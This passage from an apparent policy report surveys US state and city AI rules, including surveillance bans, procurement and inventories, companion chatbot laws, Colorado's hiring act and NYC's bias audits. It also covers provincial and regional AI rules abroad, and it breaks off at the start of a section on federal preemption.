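Cities regulated their own surveillance tools before they regulated AI in general. A 2017 Seattle ordinance requires city departments to write a surveillance impact report, hold a public meeting and get the council's approval before acquiring a new surveillance technology. The report covers what data the technology collects, who can see that data and how using the technology might affect different communities.

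On 14 May 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–1 to ban city departments from obtaining or using facial recognition, or information that comes from it. Other surveillance technology needs a board-approved policy. The supervisors soon had to amend the ban because it could have covered city-issued phones that unlock by facial recognition.

The ban also left a gap for searches by outside agencies. The police department told the board that it had asked such agencies for facial recognition searches at least five times after the ban began, though none produced a match. In March 2024, voters also let the police use new surveillance technology for up to a year before seeking approval.

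Oakland, Boston and Minneapolis banned their own departments from using facial recognition. New Orleans did the same in 2020 but relaxed its ban for serious crimes two years later. Portland, Oregon also banned private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public. The market participant doctrine does not protect Portland's ban on private use, because it regulates how businesses spend their own money.

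In late 2023 San José began the GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly local governments that share documents for buying AI. Vendors fill in the coalition's AI FactSheet with a system's purpose, the data behind it, its test results and the conditions in which it works badly. The coalition also offers standard contract terms on areas such as human oversight, the use of government data and notice of incidents. The documents bind a vendor only when an agency attaches them to a contract. A small town is unlikely to be able to negotiate its own terms with a large software company, so using the same form as hundreds of other agencies gives it more bargaining power.

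### Safety failures, privacy and bias

| Rule | In force | Harms it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle surveillance ordinance | 2017 | Privacy and civil liberties |
| San Francisco surveillance ordinance | 2019 | Privacy and civil liberties, including misidentification |
| Connecticut Public Act 23-16 | July 2023; assessments from February 2024 | Discrimination |
| California purchasing guidelines | March 2024, with a trial period until July 2024 | System failures, security, privacy and bias |
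| GovAI Coalition documents | When an agency puts them in a contract | Poor performance, bias and misuse of data |
| New York LOADinG Act, as amended | February 2025 | Undisclosed use and job losses |
| Texas SB 1964 | September 2025 | Security, poor performance and unlawful harm |
| Texas HB 149, rules for agencies | January 2026 | Undisclosed use, privacy and civil rights |
| California Executive Order N-5-26 | March 2026, certifications pending | Illegal content, bias and civil rights |

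Only California's guidelines, Texas's SB 1964 and the GovAI documents deal with safety failures, by requiring someone to examine how well a system works. None of the rules in the table makes a purchase depend on how a developer manages catastrophic risk. California could add such a condition to the certifications under N-5-26, since the order mentions public safety and its list of topics is not exhaustive. A condition about the security of the model the state is buying would be easier to defend as a buyer's concern than one about the developer's research on unreleased models.

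### California's inventory went from none to six

A 2023 law, AB 302, requires the California Department of Technology to report each year on high-risk automated systems in state agencies. The department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) covered 204 agencies. Of these, 198 replied, and none reported a high-risk system.

The Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation and the Employment Development Department were among those that replied. CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* reports that the corrections department had used COMPAS, a commercial program that assesses prisoners, for at least a decade, and that the employment department's fraud detection system had paused benefits for 600,000 people over the 2020 holidays. The 97% response rate therefore did not show whether the answers were right.

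The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) became public in June 2026, although the law sets a deadline of 1 January. This time the department surveyed 182 agencies, received 175 replies and excused the other seven. Four agencies reported six systems in use, one in development and one dropped. Three of the six belong to the corrections department. The others are the unemployment fraud detector and two products at California State University, one that supervises remote exams and one that looks for AI-written essays.

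One entry describes a corrections program that scores prisoners from 1 to 5 on how likely they are to be arrested for a felony within three years of release. A score of 5 excludes them from a program that lets people finish their sentences in the community. The corrections department cannot change an automated score, so a prisoner who thinks it is wrong has to appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record.

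CalMatters reports that the technology department credited the longer list to more thorough checking, including meetings with agencies. But the inventory describes interviews only with agencies that had reported a high-risk system. Such interviews can identify systems that don't belong on the list, and six agencies did withdraw their entries. The interviews are less likely to find a system that an agency never mentioned. The list also omits the courts and the University of California, which the law exempts, as well as the state's generative AI assistant, Poppy, and California State University's ChatGPT contract.

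Connecticut's inventory should be easier to check, because it covers all AI systems, not just those an agency considers high-risk, and records whether each had an impact assessment. In its *AI inventory*, the Department of Administrative Services promises a yearly review for accuracy and completeness. No outside audit of the inventory appears to be public.

### New York's audits

In April 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of AI at four state agencies. Government Technology reports that the state's eight-page AI policy had two sentences on managing bias and that the state had no inventory of its AI systems. DiNapoli wrote in *New York State needs better oversight* (2025) that AI use was "running well ahead of the state's ability to manage it".

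In New York's first attempt at an AI inventory, only 13 of about 100 agencies publicly reported AI that could directly affect the public (Zou, 2026, *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*). The low figure raised concerns that the state's instructions were too ambiguous. Some agencies may have had nothing to report, but California's first inventory is a reason to doubt that this was true of most of the others.

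DiNapoli's office has also audited New York City twice. It made three recommendations in 2023, and its follow-up on 27 August 2026 found that the city had only partly carried out each one, according to Smart Cities Dive. The city still had no requirements for approving AI tools or procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) adds that the city's inventory of AI tools is incomplete, that agencies report their own tools and that some risk assessments are voluntary. The city replied that its latest yearly report listed a record number of tools.

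Even a complete list of AI tools would not show whether they work. New York City's MyCity website has a chatbot for business owners, and journalists found in March 2024 that it was telling employers they could take their workers' tips, which is illegal. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* later concluded that the chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information. The city's use of the chatbot was public knowledge, but no rule required a chatbot to pass a test before it went online.

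Such a rule needs people to run the tests. A survey by the National Association of State Chief Information Officers found that many states have created AI leadership posts without enough staff, money or authority, according to StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026). In Virginia, a state watchdog found unclear rules and no guidance on assessing risk, as Mirshahi (2026) reports in *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*. New York City's council ordered the city to set up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to evaluate the city's tools and take complaints from the public. By September the city had budgeted for six positions but had announced nothing further about the office's work.

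## Which state and city duties cover chatbots and automated decisions about people?

A state or city can take its own chatbot offline if it gives bad advice, but it needs a law to act when a private company's chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager or an employer's software wrongly screens out a job applicant. The frontier laws rarely help because a single death is far below their threshold for catastrophic risk, so states and cities have written separate rules on harm to individuals. Most of these rules bind the company that offers the chatbot or uses the software, whatever the size of the model. A start-up that runs a companion app on a small free model generally has the same duties as OpenAI.

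### The first companion chatbot laws

People talk to companion chatbots as they would to a friend, partner or confidant. New York passed the first state law on them in May 2025, and it took effect on 5 November that year, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. The law (AGORA, *New York Senate Bill S3008C*, 2025) requires an operator to make reasonable efforts to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, and to refer that user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. The operator must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and every three hours while it continues. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of a violation, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund.

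California followed with *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), in force since 1 January 2026. An operator may not let its chatbot engage with users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referrals to crisis services, and the operator must publish its details. The operator must tell adults that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would be misled. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always tell them the chatbot is artificial, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexual images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. The law does not require operators to find out users' ages, so a 14-year-old who claims to be 19 loses these safeguards.

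The laws also differ in which chatbots they cover. New York's law covers only systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions and sustain a dialogue on personal matters. It excludes systems that companies design and market mainly for research or efficiency. A general assistant such as ChatGPT might therefore fall outside the law, even if some people use it as a confidant. California's law covers any chatbot capable of meeting a user's social needs. It excludes business and productivity tools only if people use them for nothing else, so a general assistant is much less likely to be exempt.

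Under California's SB 243, anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. New York's law leaves enforcement to the attorney general. A Californian family would have to prove that the operator broke the law and that this caused the injury. If the operator had a reasonable protocol that failed in one conversation, it could argue that it had complied, because the law requires it to maintain a protocol, not to prevent every harmful reply. SB 243 leaves other remedies in place, so the family could also sue for negligence.

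From July 2027, operators in California must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post data from the reports online. They must describe their protocols and state how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. That number will be hard to interpret because a company that made 10,000 referrals may have better detection than one that made 1,000, or more users, or more users in distress. The law limits the reports to listed items, which don't include the number of users, so the office cannot calculate referrals per user from the reports. The count will also exclude people whose distress the software missed.

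### Stronger rules for minors in 2026

Washington and Oregon enacted companion chatbot laws in March 2026, both effective 1 January 2027. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, calls them next-generation laws because they also address how companies design chatbots to keep users engaged. Both laws let individuals sue, and Oregon's sets damages at $1,000 per violation (Hunton, 2026, on Washington; Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026, on Oregon). Orrick also lists a Nebraska law on conversational AI, effective July 2027, and Tennessee's ban, effective since July 2026, on AI systems that present themselves as licensed mental health professionals.

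California went further on 10 September, when Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law imposes time limits for minors, requires safety plans and makes operators alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the bill. Operators can no longer rely on not knowing a user's age. They must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*.

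SB 1119 also contains requirements taken from the frontier laws. Operators must assess the risks to children every year and submit to an independent audit, and the audit reports stay confidential, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). An earlier version of the bill, summarised by CalMatters, would have required operators, from July 2027, to complete the assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot.

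New York's second law regulates what a chatbot may say to a child. Governor Hochul signed it on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not provide to anyone under 18. Some concern safety, such as promoting suicide or disordered eating, or encouraging a child to keep conversations secret. Others concern the simulated relationship, including flattery, emotional appeals, personal opinions and any suggestion that the chatbot is human or has human emotions.

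An operator can offer these features to a user only after establishing, by an approved or reasonable method, that the user is an adult. A user's own statement is enough to establish that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. Operators must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation. The act covers almost any generative chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation, so it will probably cover general assistants that could escape New York's 2025 law.

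Jim Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media called the New York act the strongest law of its kind in the country, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the same reporter that several categories are broadly worded or undefined. Her concern is reasonable, because the act says a chatbot may not suggest that it is a real or fictional human character. Read literally, that would stop a general chatbot from playing Abraham Lincoln for a history pupil.

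One ban could work against safety. A chatbot may not use what a minor told it about their mental health more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The rule makes emotional dependence less likely, but if a teenager mentions suicide on Monday, the chatbot apparently could not take that into account on Tuesday. New York's 2025 duty to detect suicidal talk still applies to what the teenager says on Tuesday. The attorney general may write rules under the act and could use them to clarify both points.

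States can also act without a chatbot law. In October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI under their general consumer-protection statutes, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults.

### Colorado's act of 2024

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024, was the first comprehensive state law on software that helps decide whether someone gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact that disadvantage a protected group.

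Reasonable care required most deployers to run a risk management programme, for which NIST's framework was an accepted model. They also had to complete an impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial change to the system. The assessment covered the system's purpose, data, performance and risk of discrimination. If deployers discovered that a system had discriminated, they had to notify the attorney general within 90 days. Developers had a similar duty to report known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination to the attorney general and to their customers. A company that did all this was presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to prove otherwise.

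Colorado's act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before its start date of 1 February 2026. They failed to agree on amendments in spring 2025, and in a special session that August they only postponed the start to 30 June 2026. Companies and legislators continued to dispute the cost of the assessments and who should be liable if a developer's software discriminated when a customer used it. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 after xAI sued. Polis signed a replacement on 14 May.

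### What the replacement keeps and drops

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. It omits legal services, which the 2024 act it replaced had included. The new act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), xAI's legal challenge could still delay it.

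| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | Dropped |
| Risk management programme | Yes | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | Yearly and after substantial changes | Dropped |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Developer gives customers documents on uses, data and limits | Yes | Kept, in simpler form |
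| Tell people that a system is in use | Yes | Kept |
| Explain an adverse decision | Yes | Kept, within 30 days |
| Let people correct wrong data | Yes | Kept |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

Suppose Maya applies for a warehouse job in Denver in March 2027. Software ranks 300 applicants, and the employer interviews the top 20, who do not include Maya. The employer must have posted a notice that it uses such software. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it must explain the software's role in plain language and tell her how to request the software's name, its developer and the kinds of personal data it used. If the data wrongly show that she has no forklift licence, she can ask the employer to correct them and to have a person with authority reconsider the decision. That person must look at the relevant evidence and may not simply default to the ranking.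 But the employer might refuse a review as commercially unreasonable, and Maya has no right to have the score corrected.

She also cannot tell from one rejection whether the software ranked women lower across all 300 applicants. The 2024 act would have required the employer to examine that risk before anyone complained. Under the replacement, the state depends much more on people like Maya to notice a problem. Existing anti-discrimination law still applies, and the new act divides liability under it between developers and deployers according to their share of the fault. The new act also voids contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination (Holland & Knight, 2026). These provisions give both companies a financial reason to test for bias, although neither is required to.

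Defenders of the change can argue that a modest law in force protects more people than an ambitious one that legislators keep postponing. The National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) calls the new framework "narrower and more practical". The law's effect will depend on the attorney general, who alone can enforce it and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a correctable violation. The legislature budgeted $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time post for this work in the first year. The attorney general must report the number of cases and warnings to the legislature every January from 2028. That duty and the 60-day rule both expire at the start of 2030, so there may be only two reports.

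### Texas looks at intent

Texas considered a bill much like Colorado's and then passed a very different one. HB 149 prohibits companies from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, and a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. If software rejected twice as many women as men because its designers had trained it carelessly, the employer would have had to investigate under Colorado's 2024 act. In Texas, the attorney general would need evidence that someone intended that result. The Texas act also does not require a private employer to tell Maya that software ranked her.

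Texas applies the same test to harmful chatbots. A company may not build or offer AI that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. This would cover a chatbot made to encourage those acts, but probably not an ordinary companion chatbot whose safeguards failed late in a long conversation. The California and New York laws address that second danger.

The intent test keeps compliance costs low because a company that does not mean to discriminate has little to document. It also makes violations hard to prove, because companies rarely record an intent to discriminate. After receiving a complaint, the attorney general can demand information about a system's purpose, training data, performance and safeguards, but must give the company 60 days to correct a violation. Penalties for a violation that the company cannot correct range from $80,000 to $200,000, higher than those for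 most duties in this section. Individuals cannot sue under the act.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

Only New York City has several years of evidence on a duty to check such software for bias. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since 5 July 2023, prohibits employers from using certain hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and notify candidates. This duty falls on the employer, whereas the Illinois audit duty falls on frontier developers. However, a vendor usually built the hiring tool and holds most of the data.

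The audit compares how often a tool favours people of each sex and race. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that posts the result may keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5, although other laws might forbid its use.

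The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer that gives a software score 40% of the weight and the interview and references 30% each therefore needs an audit, while another using the same software needs none if it gives the interview 40% and the score and references 30% each. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and no one outside can see the weights.

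Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether a job seeker could find employers' audit reports and notices. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, mostly ones that had hired Cornell graduates, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the search had missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

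The rate of compliance with the duty to post audits is unknown, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered. The rate would be 5% if the law covered all of them, 9% if it covered 200, and 100% if it covered only the 18 that posted audits. An employer with no audit online might use no such software, might have decided that its software fell outside the definition, or might be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City, so the law changed its behaviour without producing an audit.

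Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which may make the tools look better than they are. Auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many tools on the market fall below that level, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Those clients had a reason to withhold a poor ratio, because it can help a rejected applicant win a discrimination case, while the city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year. California's chatbot audits are confidential, which removes some of the incentive to hide poor results but also means parents will not be able to read them.

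Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit available up to November 2024 and found 116 in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. They also showed that missing data could hide violations of the four-fifths rule. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, a ratio of 0.84, and another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and five of them advanced, the women's rate would fall to 47 out of 120, or 0.39, and the ratio to 0.78, which is below four-fifths.

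### The comptroller's review

State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli's office examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors counted violations, not companies with violations. Their count also understates the gaps in the city's knowledge, because the 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had already published audits, which left out any employer that had posted nothing.

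The department relied mainly on complaints, and few people made them. When the auditors called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a working helpline would receive few complaints, because applicants can rarely tell whether software rejected them or whether the law covers that software.

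The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. But it did not know which employers the law covers, so it was unlikely to have seen such evidence. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why complaints are so rare or to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while the comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement.

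A small change to the law would make it easier to tell why an employer has not published an audit. The city could require every large employer to file a yearly statement that it uses no hiring software, uses software outside the definition, or has had an audit, with a reason for any exemption. Officials could then check a sample, and a false statement would be a violation. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a public register of audits, which would save researchers from having to search for them.

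Colorado will face the same difficulty in January. Deployers there will decide for themselves whether the software they use "materially influences" a decision, and those that decide it does not will send no notices. The attorney general may adopt rules that presume such influence in certain cases. If the rules presumed it for all software that ranks job applicants, for example, employers would have much less room to exempt themselves.

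## What have provinces, regions and cities outside the United States required?

Outside the United States, most provincial, regional and city rules on AI bind public bodies or promote local industry. None of the rules compared here requires a developer to publish a safety framework or report a dangerous model, as California does. The table lists rules with some practical force, even if only inside a government, and leaves out the non-binding strategy papers that several governments have published.

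| Rule | Status | Who must comply | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec's Law 25, automated decisions | In force since September 2023 | Businesses; a parallel rule covers public bodies | Privacy regulator, which can impose penalties |
| Ontario's 2024 act, AI provisions | In force since January 2025, without the regulations that would apply them | Nobody yet | Nobody yet |
| Ontario's AI directive | In effect since December 2024 | Ministries and provincial agencies | The government itself |
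| New South Wales assessment framework | Since March 2022, redesigned in January 2026 | State agencies | Office for AI and a review committee |
| Shenzhen AI regulation | In force since November 2022 | City departments and AI companies | City departments |
| Shanghai AI regulation | In force since October 2022 | City departments and AI companies | City departments |
| Shenzhen self-driving vehicle regulation | In force since August 2022 | Manufacturers, owners and drivers | Traffic police and other city departments |
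| Amsterdam and Helsinki registers | Since September 2020, voluntary | City departments, as a matter of policy | The cities themselves |
| Galicia's Law 2/2025 | Enacted in April 2025 | Regional administration and its public bodies | Regional government |

### Quebec's rule on automated decisions

Quebec's Law 25 (2021) rewrote the province's privacy rules, including its *Act Respecting the Protection of Personal Information in the Private Sector* (1993). Most of the changes for businesses took effect on 22 September 2023, according to *Québec Privacy Law Reform*, a guide by the law firm BLG.

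Since then, a business that bases a decision "exclusively" on automated processing of personal information has had to tell the person so by the time it announces the decision. If the person asks, the business must also disclose what information it used, the reasons and main factors behind the decision, and the person's right to have the information corrected. It must let the person put their case to an employee who can review the decision.

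The word "exclusively" leaves out many decisions. The rule applies if a bank's software refuses a loan on its own, but if a loan officer reads the software's recommendation and signs the refusal, the bank can argue that the rule does not apply, even if the officer always agrees with the software. Colorado's 2026 act would cover both refusals if the software materially influenced them.

Quebec's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, can open an inquiry without a complaint, inspect a company's premises and demand documents from anyone. California's Office of Emergency Services has none of these powers. If a company does not tell people about an automated decision or does not let them respond, the regulator can impose a penalty of up to C$10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The company avoids the penalty if the regulator accepts its undertaking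 to fix the problem and the company does what it promised.

The regulator has been slow to use these powers. In a 9 January 2026 reply to a request for records about data breaches, the Commission d'accès à l'information (2026) wrote that it had not yet imposed any penalty. Some companies may have corrected problems without being penalised, but the regulator also says it lacks resources. According to its five-year report, *Transparence et vie privée* (2026), its authorised staff grew from 73 to 92 between 2021–22 and 2026–27, which did not keep pace with its new responsibilities.

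According to the same report, giving individuals control over their data may not protect privacy well enough, because people often cannot see what organisations infer about them. Businesses in Quebec must already assess the privacy risks of a new information system that handles personal data. The regulator wants them to add an analysis of the algorithm's effects if the system will make automated decisions about people. Colorado's abandoned 2024 act included a similar duty.

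### Ontario's act and its directive

A schedule to the Government of Ontario's *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024* (2024) would require public bodies to tell the public how they use AI, adopt an accountability framework, manage risks and, for some uses, put a person in charge of oversight. The Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025) brought the AI provisions into force on 29 January 2025.

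The AI provisions of Ontario's Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act still have no practical effect, because they apply only to the bodies and circumstances that the provincial cabinet names in regulations. Hicks Morley's *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026) notes that the government filed regulations on cybersecurity and pupils' data in March 2026, but none on AI. The province's guide to the act, *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act*, lists only those two regulations, and no AI regulation appears to have followed by early December.

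Future regulations could cover city governments, school boards and children's aid societies as well as provincial bodies. Citizens would struggle to enforce them because the act contains no penalties and creates no duty of care on which someone could sue. A public body's decision also remains valid even if the body broke the AI rules in making it.

Civil servants in Ontario must follow the Government of Ontario's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive*, which a cabinet committee issued with effect from 1 December 2024. Before using AI in a policy, programme or service, a ministry must document the problem, decide whether AI is justified, rate the risk and apply matching safeguards. It must also help publish a list of its AI uses. It must tell people when they are dealing with AI or when AI is involved in a decision that directly affects them, but the directive creates no new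 right of appeal.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined practice in 2025 and found large gaps. Only 1,800 of 55,000 staff had completed the optional training on responsible use. Staff had visited about 400 AI websites in five months, and a security tool rated 244 of them unsafe. The auditor also found that a ministry had not met the directive's requirements when it bought a facial recognition service to check identities. The vendor had tested the service on 214 people, too few to represent Ontario's population.

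Ontario's purchasing agency approved 20 suppliers of software that writes up doctors' conversations with patients. In the agency's own tests, 12 of the systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and nine invented information. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points used to score bidders, while a presence in Ontario was worth 159. Bidders needed 371 points to qualify. Accuracy, security and bias controls together were worth 93, so a bidder could have scored zero on all three and still qualified with 437.

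### The New South Wales framework

New South Wales, the Australian state that includes Sydney, requires its agencies to assess every use of AI under a common framework. The framework is government policy, not a statute. Digital NSW, the state's digital government office, dates the first version to March 2022. Pollock (2026), in *NSW govt redesigns AI framework for agencies*, reported a new version in January 2026.

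The earlier version could take more than 40 hours to complete and left agencies to judge the risk themselves. According to Digital NSW, an agency using the new version answers 16 questions about matters such as how independently the system acts, what data it uses and which decisions it affects. The form then calculates whether the risk is low, medium or high. An agency can no longer choose a convenient rating directly, but the rating still depends on the agency's own answers.

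Higher-risk projects need a deeper assessment. GovTech Review's *NSW announces framework to strengthen AI oversight* gives the example of a chatbot that could collect sensitive personal information and influence the advice people receive. The agency would have to complete a privacy assessment and cybersecurity and legal reviews, and submit the chatbot to the state's AI Review Committee.

In 2021 the state's ombudsman found that Revenue NSW, which collects fines, had unlawfully used automation to order withdrawals from debtors' bank accounts without human oversight, before the state adopted the framework. Some of the orders emptied the accounts of people living on welfare payments, according to iTnews' *Revenue NSW directed to document its AI risk*. Auditors later suggested that the agency check its tools against the framework, but noted that it did not have to.

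The Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) examined ten agencies that make significant use of AI or could do so. Some had not completed the required assessments, particularly for projects that began before the framework. All ten kept registers of their AI, but four recorded only the systems they had assessed, so their registers omit any system that missed its assessment. The auditors want agencies to assess all required systems by 30 June 2027.

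### Shenzhen and Shanghai

Shenzhen and Shanghai passed binding AI regulations in 2022, but these are mainly industrial policy. They direct city departments to support AI companies with data, computing power, funding and opportunities to try out products. Shenzhen lets companies test low-risk products that meet advanced international standards even if no Chinese standard exists yet. Shanghai lets its departments draw up a list of minor violations that they will not punish.

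Both regulations also set stricter rules for high-risk AI. In Shenzhen, officials are to assess high-risk applications in advance, while lower-risk ones only have to be disclosed beforehand and supervised afterwards. Shanghai lists high-risk products and requires a compliance review for them. Each city also provides for an expert body on AI ethics. Unlike the American frontier laws, neither regulation sets a computing threshold or defines a catastrophe that companies must guard against. Neither city appears to have published how many products it has reviewed as high-risk, so the effect on safety is unknown.

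Shenzhen's regulation on self-driving vehicles is much more specific. A car without a human driver must be fully autonomous and may use only the areas and roads that the traffic police have designated. Partly autonomous cars need a driver who can take over. Vehicles must record their position, driving mode and video for at least the 90 seconds before a crash or fault. If a driverless car is at fault in a crash, its owner or manager compensates the victim and can then recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash.

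These rules make it easier to establish who pays after a crash. Shenzhen does not appear to publish collision reports as California does, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether its rules have made the cars safer.

### Amsterdam, Helsinki and Galicia

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their algorithms in September 2020. An entry explains in plain language what a system does, what data it uses, how people oversee it and what risks the city has identified. No statute required the registers when they began, and a department that leaves out a system faces no fine. Like the American inventories, the registers do not show which systems a city has left out.

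In 2023 Amsterdam tested a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, after spending years trying to make it fair. When run on real applications, the model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, and the city abandoned it. A description of the model in a register could not have revealed this problem.

Galicia, an autonomous region in north-western Spain, passed Law 2/2025 on AI in April 2025. The law sets principles for the regional administration and its public bodies, including transparency and human oversight, and promotes the use of AI in the regional economy. It affects private companies mostly through that promotion and imposes no frontier safety duties on them. No evaluation of the law's results appears to be public yet.

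### Why no region has copied California

Quebec comes closest to regulating model developers, through its privacy law. The province's privacy regulator argues in its five-year report that collecting personal information from the web in bulk, a common way to gather training data, is incompatible with that law in several respects, and it asks the legislature to regulate the practice explicitly. But the regulator's concern is the misuse of personal information, and a developer could follow every privacy rule and still release a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

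Where AI developers are based explains only part of the difference. California has far more leading developers than any of these places. But Tencent and Huawei are based in Shenzhen, and the model developer Cohere is based in Toronto, and neither Shenzhen nor Ontario has a frontier AI law.

Rules for public bodies are also easier to adopt. Ontario's cabinet committee and the New South Wales government could instruct their own staff without needing a new statute or overcoming opposition from companies. This may explain the pattern, but a comparison of a handful of selected governments cannot establish its cause.

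### How much room higher law leaves

Galicia probably could not enact a copy of SB 53. The EU AI Act applies directly in every member state, and one of its purposes is to stop national restrictions on AI from dividing the European market. The act lets member states go further only in certain areas, such as protecting workers from their employers' use of AI and restricting remote biometric identification. For the matters it harmonises, it therefore works much like ceiling preemption with a savings clause. Only the European Commission can enforce the act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. Within the limits of its national constitution, a region can still organise its own administration, fund research and set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies test AI under official supervision.

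In China, local regulations may not contradict national law, but in 1992 the national legislature gave Shenzhen the unusual power to make regulations for its special economic zone that depart from ordinary national rules. This let the city legislate for driverless cars before national traffic law dealt with them. Shenzhen has much less freedom over generative AI. National rules require companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer the public a service that could influence public opinion. Provincial internet offices handle part of that process, but the national government wrote the rules and can change them.

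If a Canadian province has a privacy law substantially similar to the federal one, as Quebec does, the provincial law applies within the province instead, which is close to the reverse of preemption. The federal government's proposed AI act lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended. Quebec and Ontario therefore have more freedom to regulate AI developers than Galicia or Shanghai, but neither has used it to address catastrophic risk.

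## Can state AI laws be set aside without an act of Congress?

Congress has passed no law that preempts state AI rules as a class, so President Trump has tried to curb them with the powers he already has. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and directs federal agencies to sue states, reconsider grants to them and reinterpret existing federal law. Nearly a year later, no court appears to have struck down a state AI law because of the order.

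### Why an executive order cannot repeal a state law

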